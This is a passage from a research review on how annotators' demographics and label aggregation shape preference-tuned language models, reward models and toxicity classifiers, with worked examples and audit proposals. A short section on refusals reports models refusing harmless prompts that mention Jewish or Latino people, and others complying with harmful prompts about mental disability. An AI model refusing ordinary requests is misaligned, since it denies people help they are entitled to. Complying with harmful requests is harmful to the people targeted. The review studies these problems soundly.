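Here s₁ measures how much more likely the tuned model is to write the preferred response than the original model was, and s₂ measures the same for the rejected response. The ratings only determine which response counts as preferred and do not appear in the formula.

Suppose a user has lost her job. One reply acknowledges her feelings, and the other lists websites with vacancies. A strict group rates the replies 4 and 2 for emotional awareness, and a generous group rates them 5 and 3. Both groups prefer the sympathetic reply, so they produce the same training pair, and the generous group's higher ratings have no effect on the model. If the generous group rates both replies 5, there is no preference to learn. It might also rate the sympathetic reply 4 and the practical one 5 because it considers help with finding work more considerate. Its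 average would still be higher than the strict group's, but its ratings would train the model away from the sympathetic reply.

The same reasoning applies to the gender result. If men gave every response a slightly lower toxicity rating than women did, the training pairs would be identical, so men's greater tolerance of toxicity is a weak explanation for why their ratings produced more toxic models. The men must have ranked some responses differently, or given more tied or inconsistent ratings. Comparing the two groups' rankings of the same responses would show which.

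### Did the groups rate the same responses?

Participants rated responses from the same set of 1,761, but each person rated only five, drawn at random, so the two groups in a comparison rated partly different responses. We can estimate the overlap by assuming that the larger group contributed only as many ratings as the smaller one. The 510 men supplied 2,550 toxicity ratings, so a response in the women's training data had about a 76% chance of also being in the men's. The chance falls to about 45% in the comparison with 208 conservatives and about 32% in the one with 138 Black participants, so the models in the latter comparison learned mostly from different responses.

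Random differences in the texts can favour one group in a single comparison, even if they favour neither on average. Using seven models does not solve this, because all seven learned from the same two sets of ratings. If the women's set happened to contain clearer examples of toxicity, all seven models tuned on it would benefit. The reported p-values, between 0.001 and 0.010, show that the differences were consistent across models, not that they would recur with other participants. A useful control would be to randomly split the participants in half many times, tune models on each half, and count how often the gap reaches 0.035.

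The groups may also differ in country and language. About half of the participants lived in Germany and read the responses in German translation. If most of the Black participants were American, the comparison between White and Black participants was partly a comparison between countries and languages. The regression on the ratings adjusted for country, but using equal numbers of ratings does not balance the training sets by country.

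Differences in how consistently men and women rated probably do not explain the gender result, since women agreed with one another about toxicity as much as men did (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38 for both). The published agreement figures for the political and ethnic groups are also for toxicity, but those comparisons used emotional awareness ratings, so the figures are of little use for judging how consistent those ratings were.

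### What the judge adds

All the scores depend on GPT-4o-mini's standards, so the experiment measured which group's ratings moved a model closer to what GPT-4o-mini rates as non-toxic or emotionally aware. If GPT-4o-mini scores sympathetic replies higher than practical ones, a group that prefers sympathetic replies will appear to train a more emotionally aware model. The other group might still prefer the model tuned on its own ratings.

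The classifier experiments tested each model on both groups' labels, which made it possible to calculate an own-group advantage. Ali and colleagues did not have the groups rate the tuned models, so their results cannot show whether each group got a model that suited it better.

To check the judge, two human experts assessed 50 responses and agreed with it 85% of the time on average. With so few responses, the true rate could plausibly be about ten percentage points higher or lower. Random errors by the judge would mostly average out over many responses, but a consistent preference for one group's style would not, and the agreement rate doesn't show whether the judge had one.

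*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) treats a language model as an extra annotator and measures which human annotators are closest to it. On three of its four datasets, the group closest to the models was women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania, and the furthest was men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. On the fourth, the closest group varied between models. These results suggest that replacing human judges with a model can favour some annotators' views over others'. They do not show that GPT-4o-mini shares women's view of toxicity, because the groups combine gender with age and region.

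### Changing the pool or changing the aggregation

Ali and colleagues also varied the method of combining toxicity ratings while keeping the participants the same. The table shows how much each method lowered toxicity compared with the original models. The numbers of labels follow from the size of the dataset and the share of responses on which participants disagreed.

| Method | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
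|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Pick one rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | About 260 | −0.039 |

The researchers conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that discarding it weakens training. The poor result for unanimous ratings is weak evidence for this. Participants disagreed on about 85% of responses, so requiring full agreement left very little training data, and the remaining responses were probably the most obvious cases. To separate the effect of discarding disagreement from the effect of having less data, the researchers could have trained on a random sample of 260 responses with all their ratings.

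Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, since both give each of the 1,761 responses one label. Averaging lowered toxicity by 0.071 more than majority voting did. Keeping every rating supplied three times as many labels as averaging but lowered toxicity by only another 0.013, so the number of labels does not seem to explain much of its advantage over majority voting.

Majority voting was also at an unusual disadvantage in this study because many votes were tied, and the researchers broke ties at random. Two annotators tie whenever they disagree. Three can tie as well because the scale has five points, and if each chose a point at random, all three would choose different points 48% of the time. Many "majority" labels were therefore one person's rating, which may be why majority voting did hardly better than picking one rating per response. A majority vote between "toxic" and "not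 toxic" among many annotators might perform quite differently.

Switching from majority voting to averaging changed toxicity about twice as much as switching from men's ratings to women's (0.071 compared with 0.035). If the effect is proportional to the share of women among annotators, a realistic change in recruitment, such as raising that share from 30% to 50%, would lower toxicity by only 0.007.

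But this does not mean that aggregation generally matters more than who annotates, because the experiment tested toxicity ratings from only one pair of groups, whose ratings differed modestly. For emotional awareness, the differences between groups look larger relative to the effect of training. Tuning on everybody's ratings raised it by 0.083, while switching from conservatives' to liberals' ratings changed it by 0.049.

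The researchers kept every rating in all three comparisons between groups, so their results cannot show whether majority voting would have widened the gap between the groups' models. Majority voting can have this effect for contested comments when one group dominates a large panel.

Other technical choices had effects of similar or greater size. Training on five-point toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.044 more than training on two-point ones, although the two-point version also discarded neutral ratings and so had less data. The researchers also compared DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards responses for scoring above the average of several attempts at the same prompt. When they trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020. That difference of 0.139 is about four times the gap between the women's and men's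 models.

### Small models and questions about gender

We would expect women and men to disagree most about questions of gender, so the gender gap might be smaller for prompts about weapons or medical advice. Other groups could differ more on other subjects. For example, annotators from different religions might agree about most of these responses but disagree about jokes involving a prophet.

Developers or users had removed or avoided safety training in all seven models. The models therefore started out more toxic than an ordinary commercial assistant, which could make any kind of tuning look more effective. Three of them also answered only 24% to 32% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing would score 25%, so their results may not predict well how more capable models would learn from the same ratings.

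The researchers tuned the models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. This takes little enough compute to make dozens of comparisons feasible. A commercial developer may train more of the model's weights, use far more preferences, and include other safety data. This could strengthen a group's influence by giving the model more examples of that group's preferences, or weaken it by adding other sources of values.

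### Reward models and African American English

Since reward models turn annotators' preferences into scores, researchers can also test them directly. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 openly available models on African American English (AAE), which they call African American Language. The models included conventional reward models and language models tuned with DPO, whose preferences can be calculated from how much tuning changed the probability of each response.

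The researchers started from RewardBench, a set of prompts that each have a better and a worse response. Removing examples that contained code left 1,843. They made AAE versions by applying ten grammatical rules and ten rules for spelling words as people pronounce them. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" They then checked whether each reward model still gave the better response the higher score.

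All 17 models were less accurate on the AAE versions, by 1 to 7 percentage points, with an average drop of 4. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One of the most accurate, internlm2-20b-reward, fell from 89% to 85%.

The team also compared the scores for the two versions of the same response. Every model gave the mainstream version a higher score on average, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. The models favored mainstream responses even when the prompt was in AAE. A language model trained with these scores would therefore tend to answer AAE speakers in mainstream English. Some users may want this. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less desirable than one that used standard English.

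However, the results were mixed when the researchers used texts written by people. They collected 2,365 AAE texts, mostly tweets, paired with human-written mainstream versions. Six reward models scored the mainstream versions significantly higher, nine scored the AAE versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. The texts had no prompts, so the models scored them as replies to an empty message. That makes the test less realistic, but the results are still a reason to doubt that all 17 models score human-written AAE lower.

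Reward models may also give the automatic translations low scores because the spelling is garbled. AAE-speaking linguistics students rated texts produced with the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for sounding natural. In the study's examples, "healthy ways to manage" became "healthy wase to manned", and "euthanize" became "ufenize". The dialect classifier from the earlier Twitter studies also barely recognised the translations as AAE. It gave the better responses an average AAE score of 0.10, up from 0.06 before translation, compared with 0.39 for the texts written by people. Adding equally odd misspellings to mainstream English would help show how much of the effect comes from the dialect.

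Translation can also change which response is better. "What is identity theft?" became "What identity theft?", which could be a denial that any theft took place. The researchers assumed the original judgements still applied and did not have AAE speakers rejudge the translated pairs.

### Why a biased reward model does not implicate its annotators

Even if the reward models are biased against AAE, the study does not show that annotators caused the bias, because the researchers tested finished models and did not vary who had labelled the training data. Annotators may have marked down responses in AAE. But the models might also be inaccurate on AAE because their training data contained very little of it, however fairly people labelled those examples. The public datasets behind these models had average AAE scores of just 0.05 to 0.08.

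A third possibility is that the bias comes from the *base model*, the language model that a developer turns into a reward model. Mire and colleagues' results offer a limited test of this, because two of their reward models, RM-Mistral-7B and one built on Gemma 2B, are listed as using the same preference dataset. On the translated texts, the Mistral model favoured mainstream English by 1.03 standard deviations and the Gemma model by 0.58. On the texts written by people, the Mistral model favoured mainstream English by 0.08, while the Gemma model favoured AAE by 0.17. The two models also differ in size and perhaps in training settings, but different annotators cannot explain the gap between their scores.

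Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the influence of base models under controlled conditions. They had ten leading reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

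The team then trained its own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same preferences and settings for both. With about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. In further tests, mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 preferences. Even with that many, reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both.

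By this standard, many preference datasets are too small to override a base model's leanings. Anthropic's 2022 dataset had just over 40,000 comparisons about harm, and the experiment with American and German participants collected ratings for only 1,761 responses. But these tests measured values such as freedom and love, not toxicity or dialect. Christian and colleagues themselves consider preference training effective at teaching models to avoid harmful content, so annotators may have more influence over harmlessness than over broader values.

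### Refusals

A toxicity score is an incomplete measure of harmlessness because it does not show how often a model refuses to answer. A refusal such as "Sorry, but I can't assist with that" is not toxic, so a model could lower its average score by declining every question about gender. The results by Ali and colleagues therefore leave open whether training on women's ratings made the models answer more politely or refuse more often.

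*Rejected Dialects* gives examples of reward models that switched between favouring help and favouring refusal when the text was changed to AAE. One wrongly favoured a refusal when a user asked how to "kill the lights" in a room, although it had chosen the helpful answer in mainstream English. Another made the opposite error on a question about a partner's PIN, favouring the response "1234" after choosing the refusal in mainstream English. Mire and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how often such switches happen or whether a language model trained on the scores would behave the same way.

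*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured refusals in finished language models. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latino people, its highest rates for any groups. Other models complied with harmful prompts instead. Airavata complied with 9.0% of those about mental disability, the highest rate for any group and model in the audit. As with toxicity classifiers that over-flag identity terms, the refusals of harmless prompts could come from annotators' preferences or from training data that mentioned these groups mostly in hateful requests. The audit did not vary the annotators, so its results cannot separate these two explanations.

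To find out how annotators affect refusals, researchers need preference data that records who made each judgement. Anthropic's public comparisons have no demographic labels, as *MixDPO* (2026) notes, so researchers cannot divide them by annotator group.

PRISM, a 2024 dataset, does include this information. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), PRISM contains judgements by 1,500 people across 75 countries, including 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, sampled to match the census by age, gender and ethnicity. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses PRISM to compare models tuned on judgements from everyone, from the representative American sample, and from a pool based on *sortition*, the random selection of a representative panel, as in a citizens' assembly.

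Comparisons between groups of annotators in PRISM are hard to interpret because participants held their own conversations with language models and rated the responses they received. Changing the group therefore also changes the topics and the responses. If a model tuned on Americans' preferences refuses more questions about abortion, this could be because Americans prefer refusals or because they asked about abortion more often.

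*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) offers a partial solution to this. The researchers trained a simple classifier on 500 judgements from one subgroup in PRISM to predict the subgroup's preferences from a language model's internal activity. They then used its predictions to label about 27,000 pairs from the whole dataset. In seven of eight tests, models tuned on these predicted labels wrote responses closer to those the subgroup preferred than models tuned directly on all of the subgroup's real judgements.

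With this method, researchers could label the same conversations with two groups' predicted preferences, which would keep the texts constant. The labels would be guesses, though, and errors would be most likely on topics a group had never discussed. The experiment also measured how similar the responses were to the preferred ones, not how often the models refused. A refusal can closely resemble a helpful answer if both repeat the user's question.

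In DICES-350, the same 123 people judged the safety of every response in 350 conversations with a language model, so differences between groups can't come from judging different texts. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) fits a separate model to each person's judgements and finds systematic differences in safety priorities between demographic groups, as well as views that a majority vote would remove. These differences are in the labels, not in the behaviour of models trained on them. The dataset is also much smaller than the one that Ali and colleagues used for tuning. It would be more useful for testing, since researchers could compare a tuned model's decisions to answer or refuse with each group's judgements of what was safe.

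## Surveys of whom the models agree with

Researchers can also survey commercial models that they cannot retrain. They give the same questions or texts to the model and to a sample of people whose age, country or politics they know, then calculate how closely the model's responses match each group's. This works on almost any finished model, but a match can have many causes besides the choice of annotators.

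### Measuring a match

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models with opinion polls. Their measure uses the *Wasserstein distance* W, the least movement between neighbouring answers that turns one set of answers into another. For a question with N ordered answers,

match = 1 − W / (N − 1)

A match of 1 means identical answers, and 0 means that everyone on one side chose the first answer and everyone on the other chose the last.

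Suppose a poll asks how often a website should delete friendly swearing. The table shows invented answers from two groups and two models.

| | Always | Often | Rarely | Never | Match with tolerant group | Match with strict group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant group | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Strict group | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Confident model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.73 | 0.60 |
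| Undecided model | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Turning the tolerant group's answers into the confident model's means moving 10% of them two steps, 20% one step, and 40% one step in the other direction. W is therefore 0.8, and the match is 1 − 0.8/3 = 0.73. The undecided model favours no answer, yet matches both groups better than the confident model does. A model can therefore score high just by spreading its answers widely.

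In other surveys, people rate many texts, and researchers calculate the correlation between a model's scores and each group's average ratings. Correlation doesn't measure how strict a group is overall. If tolerant people rate three comments 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 for toxicity and strict people rate them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, any classifier's scores have the same correlation with both groups' ratings. But a website that deletes everything rated above 0.45 would delete one comment by the tolerant group's ratings and two by the strict group's.

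### Toxicity classifiers and volunteers from many countries

In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) recruited volunteers through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in studies to learn how they compare with others. In one of their two studies, 484 people judged whether texts were hate speech. The 300 texts came from Dynahate, an existing dataset. The table shows how some groups' average judgements correlated with Dynahate's original labels and with the outputs of two commercial classifiers (Perspective and Rewire) and GPT-4.

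| Group | Judgements | Dynahate labels | Perspective | Rewire | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,831 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Asian | 644 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Black | 287 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Latino | 239 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Native English speakers | 3,622 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Non-native English speakers | 1,020 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

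Santy and her co-authors conclude that datasets and models mostly match the judgements of Western, white, college-educated and younger people. Dynahate's labels fit this pattern, and its annotators were themselves mostly young, white, British women. Perspective fits the pattern poorly. Its scores correlated weakly with every large group's judgements. The correlation was nearly the same for native and non-native speakers, and it was lower for white participants than for any other ethnic group.

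Some of the gaps may come from the number of judgements per text. White participants supplied about six and Black participants about one, so the Black average for a text was often a single person's opinion. In the chatbot safety data analysed in *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024), a typical annotator's ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the average of all 112 annotators, while the average of three annotators had a correlation of 0.72. If hate speech judgements are similarly noisy, a classifier with a true correlation of 0.6 with a group's view would show a correlation of about 0.31 when measured against one member, and 0.43 against the average of three. That could account for much of the gap between white and Black participants on Dynahate's labels. The number of judgements cannot explain why Perspective matched white participants least, because their averages were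 the most reliable.

### Opinions before and after human-feedback training

Santurkar and colleagues built their survey, OpinionQA, from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans in polls. They gave the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer, and compared the results with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The table compares two OpenAI models, davinci, which was trained without human feedback, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with it.

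| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

Davinci best matched moderates and people with low incomes, while text-davinci-003 best matched liberals and people with high incomes. Text-davinci-003 matched every group in the table, including liberals, less well than davinci did, but the drop was smallest for liberals and high earners.

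The general decline is probably due largely to the model's confidence. Text-davinci-003 typically gave one answer a probability above 99%, like the confident model in the example, while real groups are divided. On contentious topics, its answers were close to the most common answers among liberals and moderates. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%, higher than any large group of Democrats would give him.

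*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) suggests how much a model's confidence affects its match with public opinion. The experiment used OpinionQA with a small Llama model from 2024. The average distance between the model's answers and the public's was 0.22. Adjusting its confidence by the same factor on every question reduced this to 0.17, without changing which answers it ranked highest. Fine-tuning on poll percentages reduced the distance to 0.13 on questions the model had not seen. Adjusting confidence therefore achieved more than half as much improvement as fine-tuning, without teaching the model anything about particular issues.

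OpenAI's annotators may have caused the shift towards liberals and high earners. Santurkar and colleagues point out that the groups text-davinci-003 matched best resemble the contractors OpenAI surveyed for InstructGPT, who were mostly young and had degrees. They also caution that OpenAI has not published the data or described the workforce behind its commercial models. AI21's feedback-trained model shifted much less. Compared with the company's j1-grande, its match fell from 0.805 to 0.778 for very conservative people and stayed at about 0.79 for liberals. Human-feedback training therefore does not always produce a large shift, and the size of the shift presumably depends on each company's data and method.

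All nine models poorly matched the views of people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers. OpenAI's survey included almost nobody over 65, but this cannot explain the poor match in models that had no feedback training. Older people may have written less of the web text that all the models learned from.

Both surveys date from 2023 and tested models that companies have since replaced. The surveys' methods remain useful, but their scores do not describe current assistants.

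### Whose opinions reward models favour

A reward model scores responses, so Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had to convert scores into opinions. Yang paired each of 493 OpinionQA questions with each possible answer, had seven open reward models score the pairs, and turned the scores r into shares:

share of answer i = e^(rᵢ) / (sum of e^(rⱼ) over all answers j)

If one reward model scores two answers 2 and 1, the shares are 73% and 27%. If another scores them 4 and 2, the shares are 88% and 12%, although both models rank the answers the same way. The size of the match therefore depends partly on how widely a reward model spreads its scores. Yang found that the match varied more between reward models than between groups. On the PRISM conversations, the match with all participants together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930.

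Yang therefore focused on the order of the groups. On OpinionQA, the reward models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. Yang compared the models' orderings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.67 across pairs of models. It was much higher for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83) than for ethnic groups (0.30) or citizenship status (0.05), so the models did not consistently favour the same ethnic groups.

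Contrary to Yang's argument, the groups' average ranks could differ even if the reward models had independent preferences. A reward model that barely distinguishes between the answers will match groups with divided opinions better than groups whose members nearly all choose an extreme answer. Several such models would rank the groups similarly even if none had learned anything about them. Scoring the answers at random and recalculating the ranks would show how much of the 0.67 arises this way.

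If the pattern is real, it looks less like text-davinci-003's than like that of the OpinionQA models without feedback training, which also matched people with low incomes best. This would fit Christian and colleagues' finding that reward models inherit values from the language models they are built on. Yang tested reward models from 2023 and did not train any language models with them, so the survey cannot show whether their leanings would carry over to an assistant trained with them.

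### GPT-4 as a judge of safety

Political opinions are only loosely related to what people consider a harmful reply. Movva and colleagues tested safety judgements directly by asking GPT-4 to rate the chatbot conversations in DICES-350 on criteria that included harm, unfair bias and misinformation. When reduced to safe or unsafe, GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the share of annotators who called a conversation unsafe. This was higher than 81% of individual annotators achieved, but lower than the 0.72 for the average of three annotators.

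GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that most annotators called unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal matter. GPT-4 was stricter in 21 other conversations, usually because the chatbot had repeated a stereotype or failed to condemn a hateful remark. Averaging more of GPT-4's ratings would not remove differences like these, because they come from different standards rather than random mistakes.

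The researchers then compared GPT-4 with ten groups defined by race and gender. No group's correlation with GPT-4 differed clearly from those of randomly assembled groups of the same size. But the random groups' correlations varied widely, from 0.44 to 0.64 for groups the size of the Latina one, so a sizeable difference could have gone unnoticed. The dataset is large enough to show that the groups rate safety differently, but too small to show which of them GPT-4 matches best.

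GPT-4 also failed to predict which of two racial groups would find a conversation more unsafe. Its predictions barely correlated with the real differences between white annotators and Black, Asian or Latino ones. A developer could not have relied on GPT-4 to predict the judgements of people missing from an annotator pool, although models trained to predict a targeted group's judgements may do better.

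*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) helps explain why such surveys often conflict. Across five datasets with about 220,000 judgements of offensive language, race affected how well language models matched annotators, but the effect differed between datasets. The difficulty of the texts, the annotators' sensitivity and the agreement within each group explained more of the variation than demographic traits did. A model can seem to favour a group only because the group's members agree with one another, which makes their average easier to match.

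### Letting different people choose the model

People can also judge models directly. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had participants rate responses from up to four models at a time, drawn from a pool of 21. One model rose seven places in the rankings when the researchers counted only participants in Africa, and another fell seven places when they counted only those in Asia. Rankings also depended on the topics of conversation, which participants chose themselves, so the regional differences do not purely reflect taste. Rankings based on samples of 100 people were also noisy.

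The researchers then simulated different groups choosing one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew a small panel from a sample that roughly matched the American population, let the panel's ratings pick a model, and calculated how well that model suited various parts of the population. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a worse model. Panels of 100 men chose models that suited the whole population less well than those chosen by representative panels of the same size.

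Panels of 100 white people made choices that appeared to suit the population as a whole better than those of representative panels of the same size, but suited non-white people worse. White people are a majority of the population, so their preferences count most in the average. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have had a reason to exclude non-white people from the panel.

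No model was the favourite of most participants. When the most popular model competed with three others, it was a participant's favourite 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The simulation involved choosing between finished models, whereas Ali and colleagues tuned models on different groups' ratings. The simulation shows that it matters who is on the panel that selects a model, which is relevant to companies that test several versions before releasing one.

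### What a match does not prove

A model can match a group's opinions without learning from its members' ratings. Jo's small model came closer to American opinion because it learned from published poll percentages, and nobody in the polls had rated its answers. A model without feedback training can also pick up a group's views from books and websites. If a chatbot's answers match the opinions of young graduates, the cause could be their ratings, but it could also be the large amount of text they have written.

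A model and human annotators can also agree because they were given similar instructions. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.64 between GPT-4o's safety labels and those of human annotators. The annotators' guidelines mirrored GPT-4o's prompt, so some of this agreement may come from the shared rules.

A survey that forces a choice between four answers may also record opinions that users would seldom encounter. The OpinionQA models rarely declined to answer, with refusal rates as low as 1–2%, although developers encourage feedback-trained models not to take sides on contentious issues. In an ordinary conversation, the same models might have listed arguments or refused.

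Annotators can also shape a model without making its opinions resemble theirs. The InstructGPT contractors included Filipinos and Bangladeshis, but OpenAI chose them partly because they agreed with its researchers. If they followed OpenAI's guidelines, their work would have moved the model towards the researchers' standards rather than towards Filipino or Bangladeshi opinion.

A model's score can match a group's average without matching any member's opinion. If half the group finds a joke harmless and half finds it vile, the average falls in the middle, where no member's opinion lies.

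### Three meanings of "represent"

Even a developer that could measure every group's opinions perfectly would have to decide what it means for annotators to represent the public. It could mean that their opinions match the public's, that the public has authorised them to decide, or that they protect the people whom the decisions affect.

A hypothetical national broadcaster needs a filter for its comment pages. About 5% of the country speaks a dialect in which a common greeting contains a swear word. The table shows what share of people would delete each of two kinds of comment.

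| Comment | Dialect speakers | Everyone else | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| The greeting | 10% | 60% | 57.5% |
| A joke mocking the dialect | 80% | 30% | 32.5% |

If representing people means matching their opinions, the broadcaster should recruit a large random sample of the country. A filter trained on the sample's majority labels would delete the greeting and keep the joke. Both decisions would go against dialect speakers, even though the labels would accurately record public opinion.

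If representation means authorisation, the broadcaster should ask who has the right to decide. Parliament might set up a board, or an assembly drawn by lot might choose one, and the board would appoint the annotators. Even a dozen annotators with opinions quite unlike the country's would represent the public, because the public could instruct and replace them through the board. They could rule either way on both comments. A sample of crowdworkers has no such mandate, however closely it matches the census. Kirk and her co-authors acknowledge a related limit in their own work, calling participation "thin" because the people who give feedback do not usually share in the benefits or profits.

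If the purpose of representation is protection, the annotator pool should consist mainly of dialect speakers, because they lose their greetings when the filter is too strict and have to read the jokes when it is too lenient. A filter trained on their majority labels would keep the greeting and delete the joke. But a twentieth of the country would then decide what everyone else may write. The filter also affects the people who tell the joke, and somebody has to judge whether losing a joke matters as much as being mocked.

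Surveys of whom a model agrees with test only the first of these meanings. Low agreement with dialect speakers could alert the broadcaster to a problem. But the filter could agree closely with the country as a whole and still be illegitimate or treat dialect speakers unfairly.

### The case for trained experts

The broadcaster could also write a policy, such as deleting insults and keeping friendly swearing, and hire trained experts to apply it. Public opinion is a poor guide to whether a particular comment is friendly when 95% of the public doesn't speak the dialect. A linguist who knows the dialect would recognise the greeting. Similarly, a chemist can judge whether a set of instructions would produce a poisonous gas, while most randomly chosen people cannot.

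A fixed policy also makes decisions more predictable. Röttger and colleagues found that annotators agree far more when they follow detailed guidelines. Two people who post the same greeting should get the same result, whoever labels it. Someone whose comment is removed can also appeal to a written rule, and a reviewer can check whether the annotator applied it correctly, but there is no comparable way to appeal a decision based on annotators' personal opinions.

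Some annotation requires skills that a representative sample would lack. *IndicSafe* used 18 bilingual annotators to label 3,000 responses in several languages as safe, unsafe, refusals or ambiguous. The annotators had detailed guidelines with examples, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels. Many people in a sample representative of one country could not have read most of the responses.

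These advantages depend on the policy. If it bans all profanity, well-trained experts will delete the greeting every time, and their high agreement will make the labels look excellent. Experts with similar backgrounds may also all read the joke the same way when deciding whether it is an insult. A senior reviewer who settles disagreements makes the labels more consistent, but unless the dataset keeps the original votes, nobody can later see that the experts were divided.

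Experts therefore have the strongest claim to decide where the rule is settled and applying it takes knowledge, but they have no special claim to decide whether mocking a dialect is acceptable. The broadcaster could let an authorised body adopt the policy after hearing from dialect speakers, and employ experts to apply it. That body could also decide on comments the policy doesn't clearly cover, so that experts don't settle them by their own values.

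## How the choice of annotators could be audited

Suppose the broadcaster has bought a filter that deletes the dialect greeting and keeps the joke. The cause may be the vendor's annotators, their instructions, the texts they labelled or the way the filter learned from the labels. An audit can test these explanations in six steps. Some steps need *inside access*, meaning access to the developer's labels, training texts or training code.

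| Step | What it reveals about the cause | Inside access |
|---|---|---|
| State whom the filter should serve | Nothing, but it settles whose judgement counts as correct | Not needed |
| Document the annotators and instructions | Rules out causes that the records contradict | Needed |
| Have a second pool relabel a sample | Makes the annotators an unlikely cause if both pools' labels match | Needed for the original labels and instructions |
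| Retrain or reweight | Rules out the annotators as the main cause if the errors persist | Needed |
| Compare calibration and false positives by group | Nothing, but it shows whether the filter treats groups differently | Not needed if auditors can query the filter |
| Publish the results | Nothing, but others can check the conclusions | Needed for the developer's own records |

### Stating whom the filter should serve

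Before anyone collects new labels, the broadcaster should write down whose judgement will decide which comments. Otherwise it could wait for the results and choose the pool of annotators that makes the filter look best.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a way for developers to specify their choice of annotators precisely, by giving each kind of annotator a number of seats on a jury. The system learns to predict how every annotator in a dataset would rate a comment. It then repeatedly draws annotators to fill the seats and averages each jury's predicted ratings. Its output is the median of those averages.

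In the broadcaster's country, 10% of dialect speakers and 60% of other people would delete the greeting. For the joke, the figures are 80% and 30%. Suppose a jury has twelve seats and deletes a comment if the average probability that a member would delete it is above 50%. With up to two dialect speakers, the jury deletes the greeting and keeps the joke. With three or four it keeps both, and with five or more it keeps the greeting and deletes the joke. Two seats would give dialect speakers more than three times their share of the population, yet the jury would make the same decisions as one with no dialect speakers, so "we included dialect speakers" is too vague an aim to audit.

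### Documenting the annotators

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed *data statements* in 2018. A data statement accompanies a language dataset and describes why its builders chose the texts, which variety of language the texts are in, and who wrote and annotated them. *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) cites this proposal and similar ones, such as datasheets and "nutrition labels" for datasets. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) concentrates on annotation, with questions about how developers framed the task, selected and paid annotators, and analysed their disagreements.

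These records can rule out some explanations. For example, if the guidelines explicitly exempted friendly swearing, a ban on profanity did not cause the filter to delete the greeting. But the records cannot show that the annotators followed the guidelines. Outsiders also depend on the developer to release the records, which few commercial developers now do.

*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) adds a machine-readable field for annotators' demographics. An auditor could use it to search many datasets for annotator pools that include no one from a particular group. The paper demonstrates the format on DICES, the set of chatbot safety ratings.

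*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes the annotators of DICES-350, the smaller part of the dataset, in unusual detail. The researchers aimed to recruit 120 Americans, divided equally among twelve combinations of age and race. They recruited 123 but excluded 19 from their analysis for low-quality work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 included 25 white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial people.

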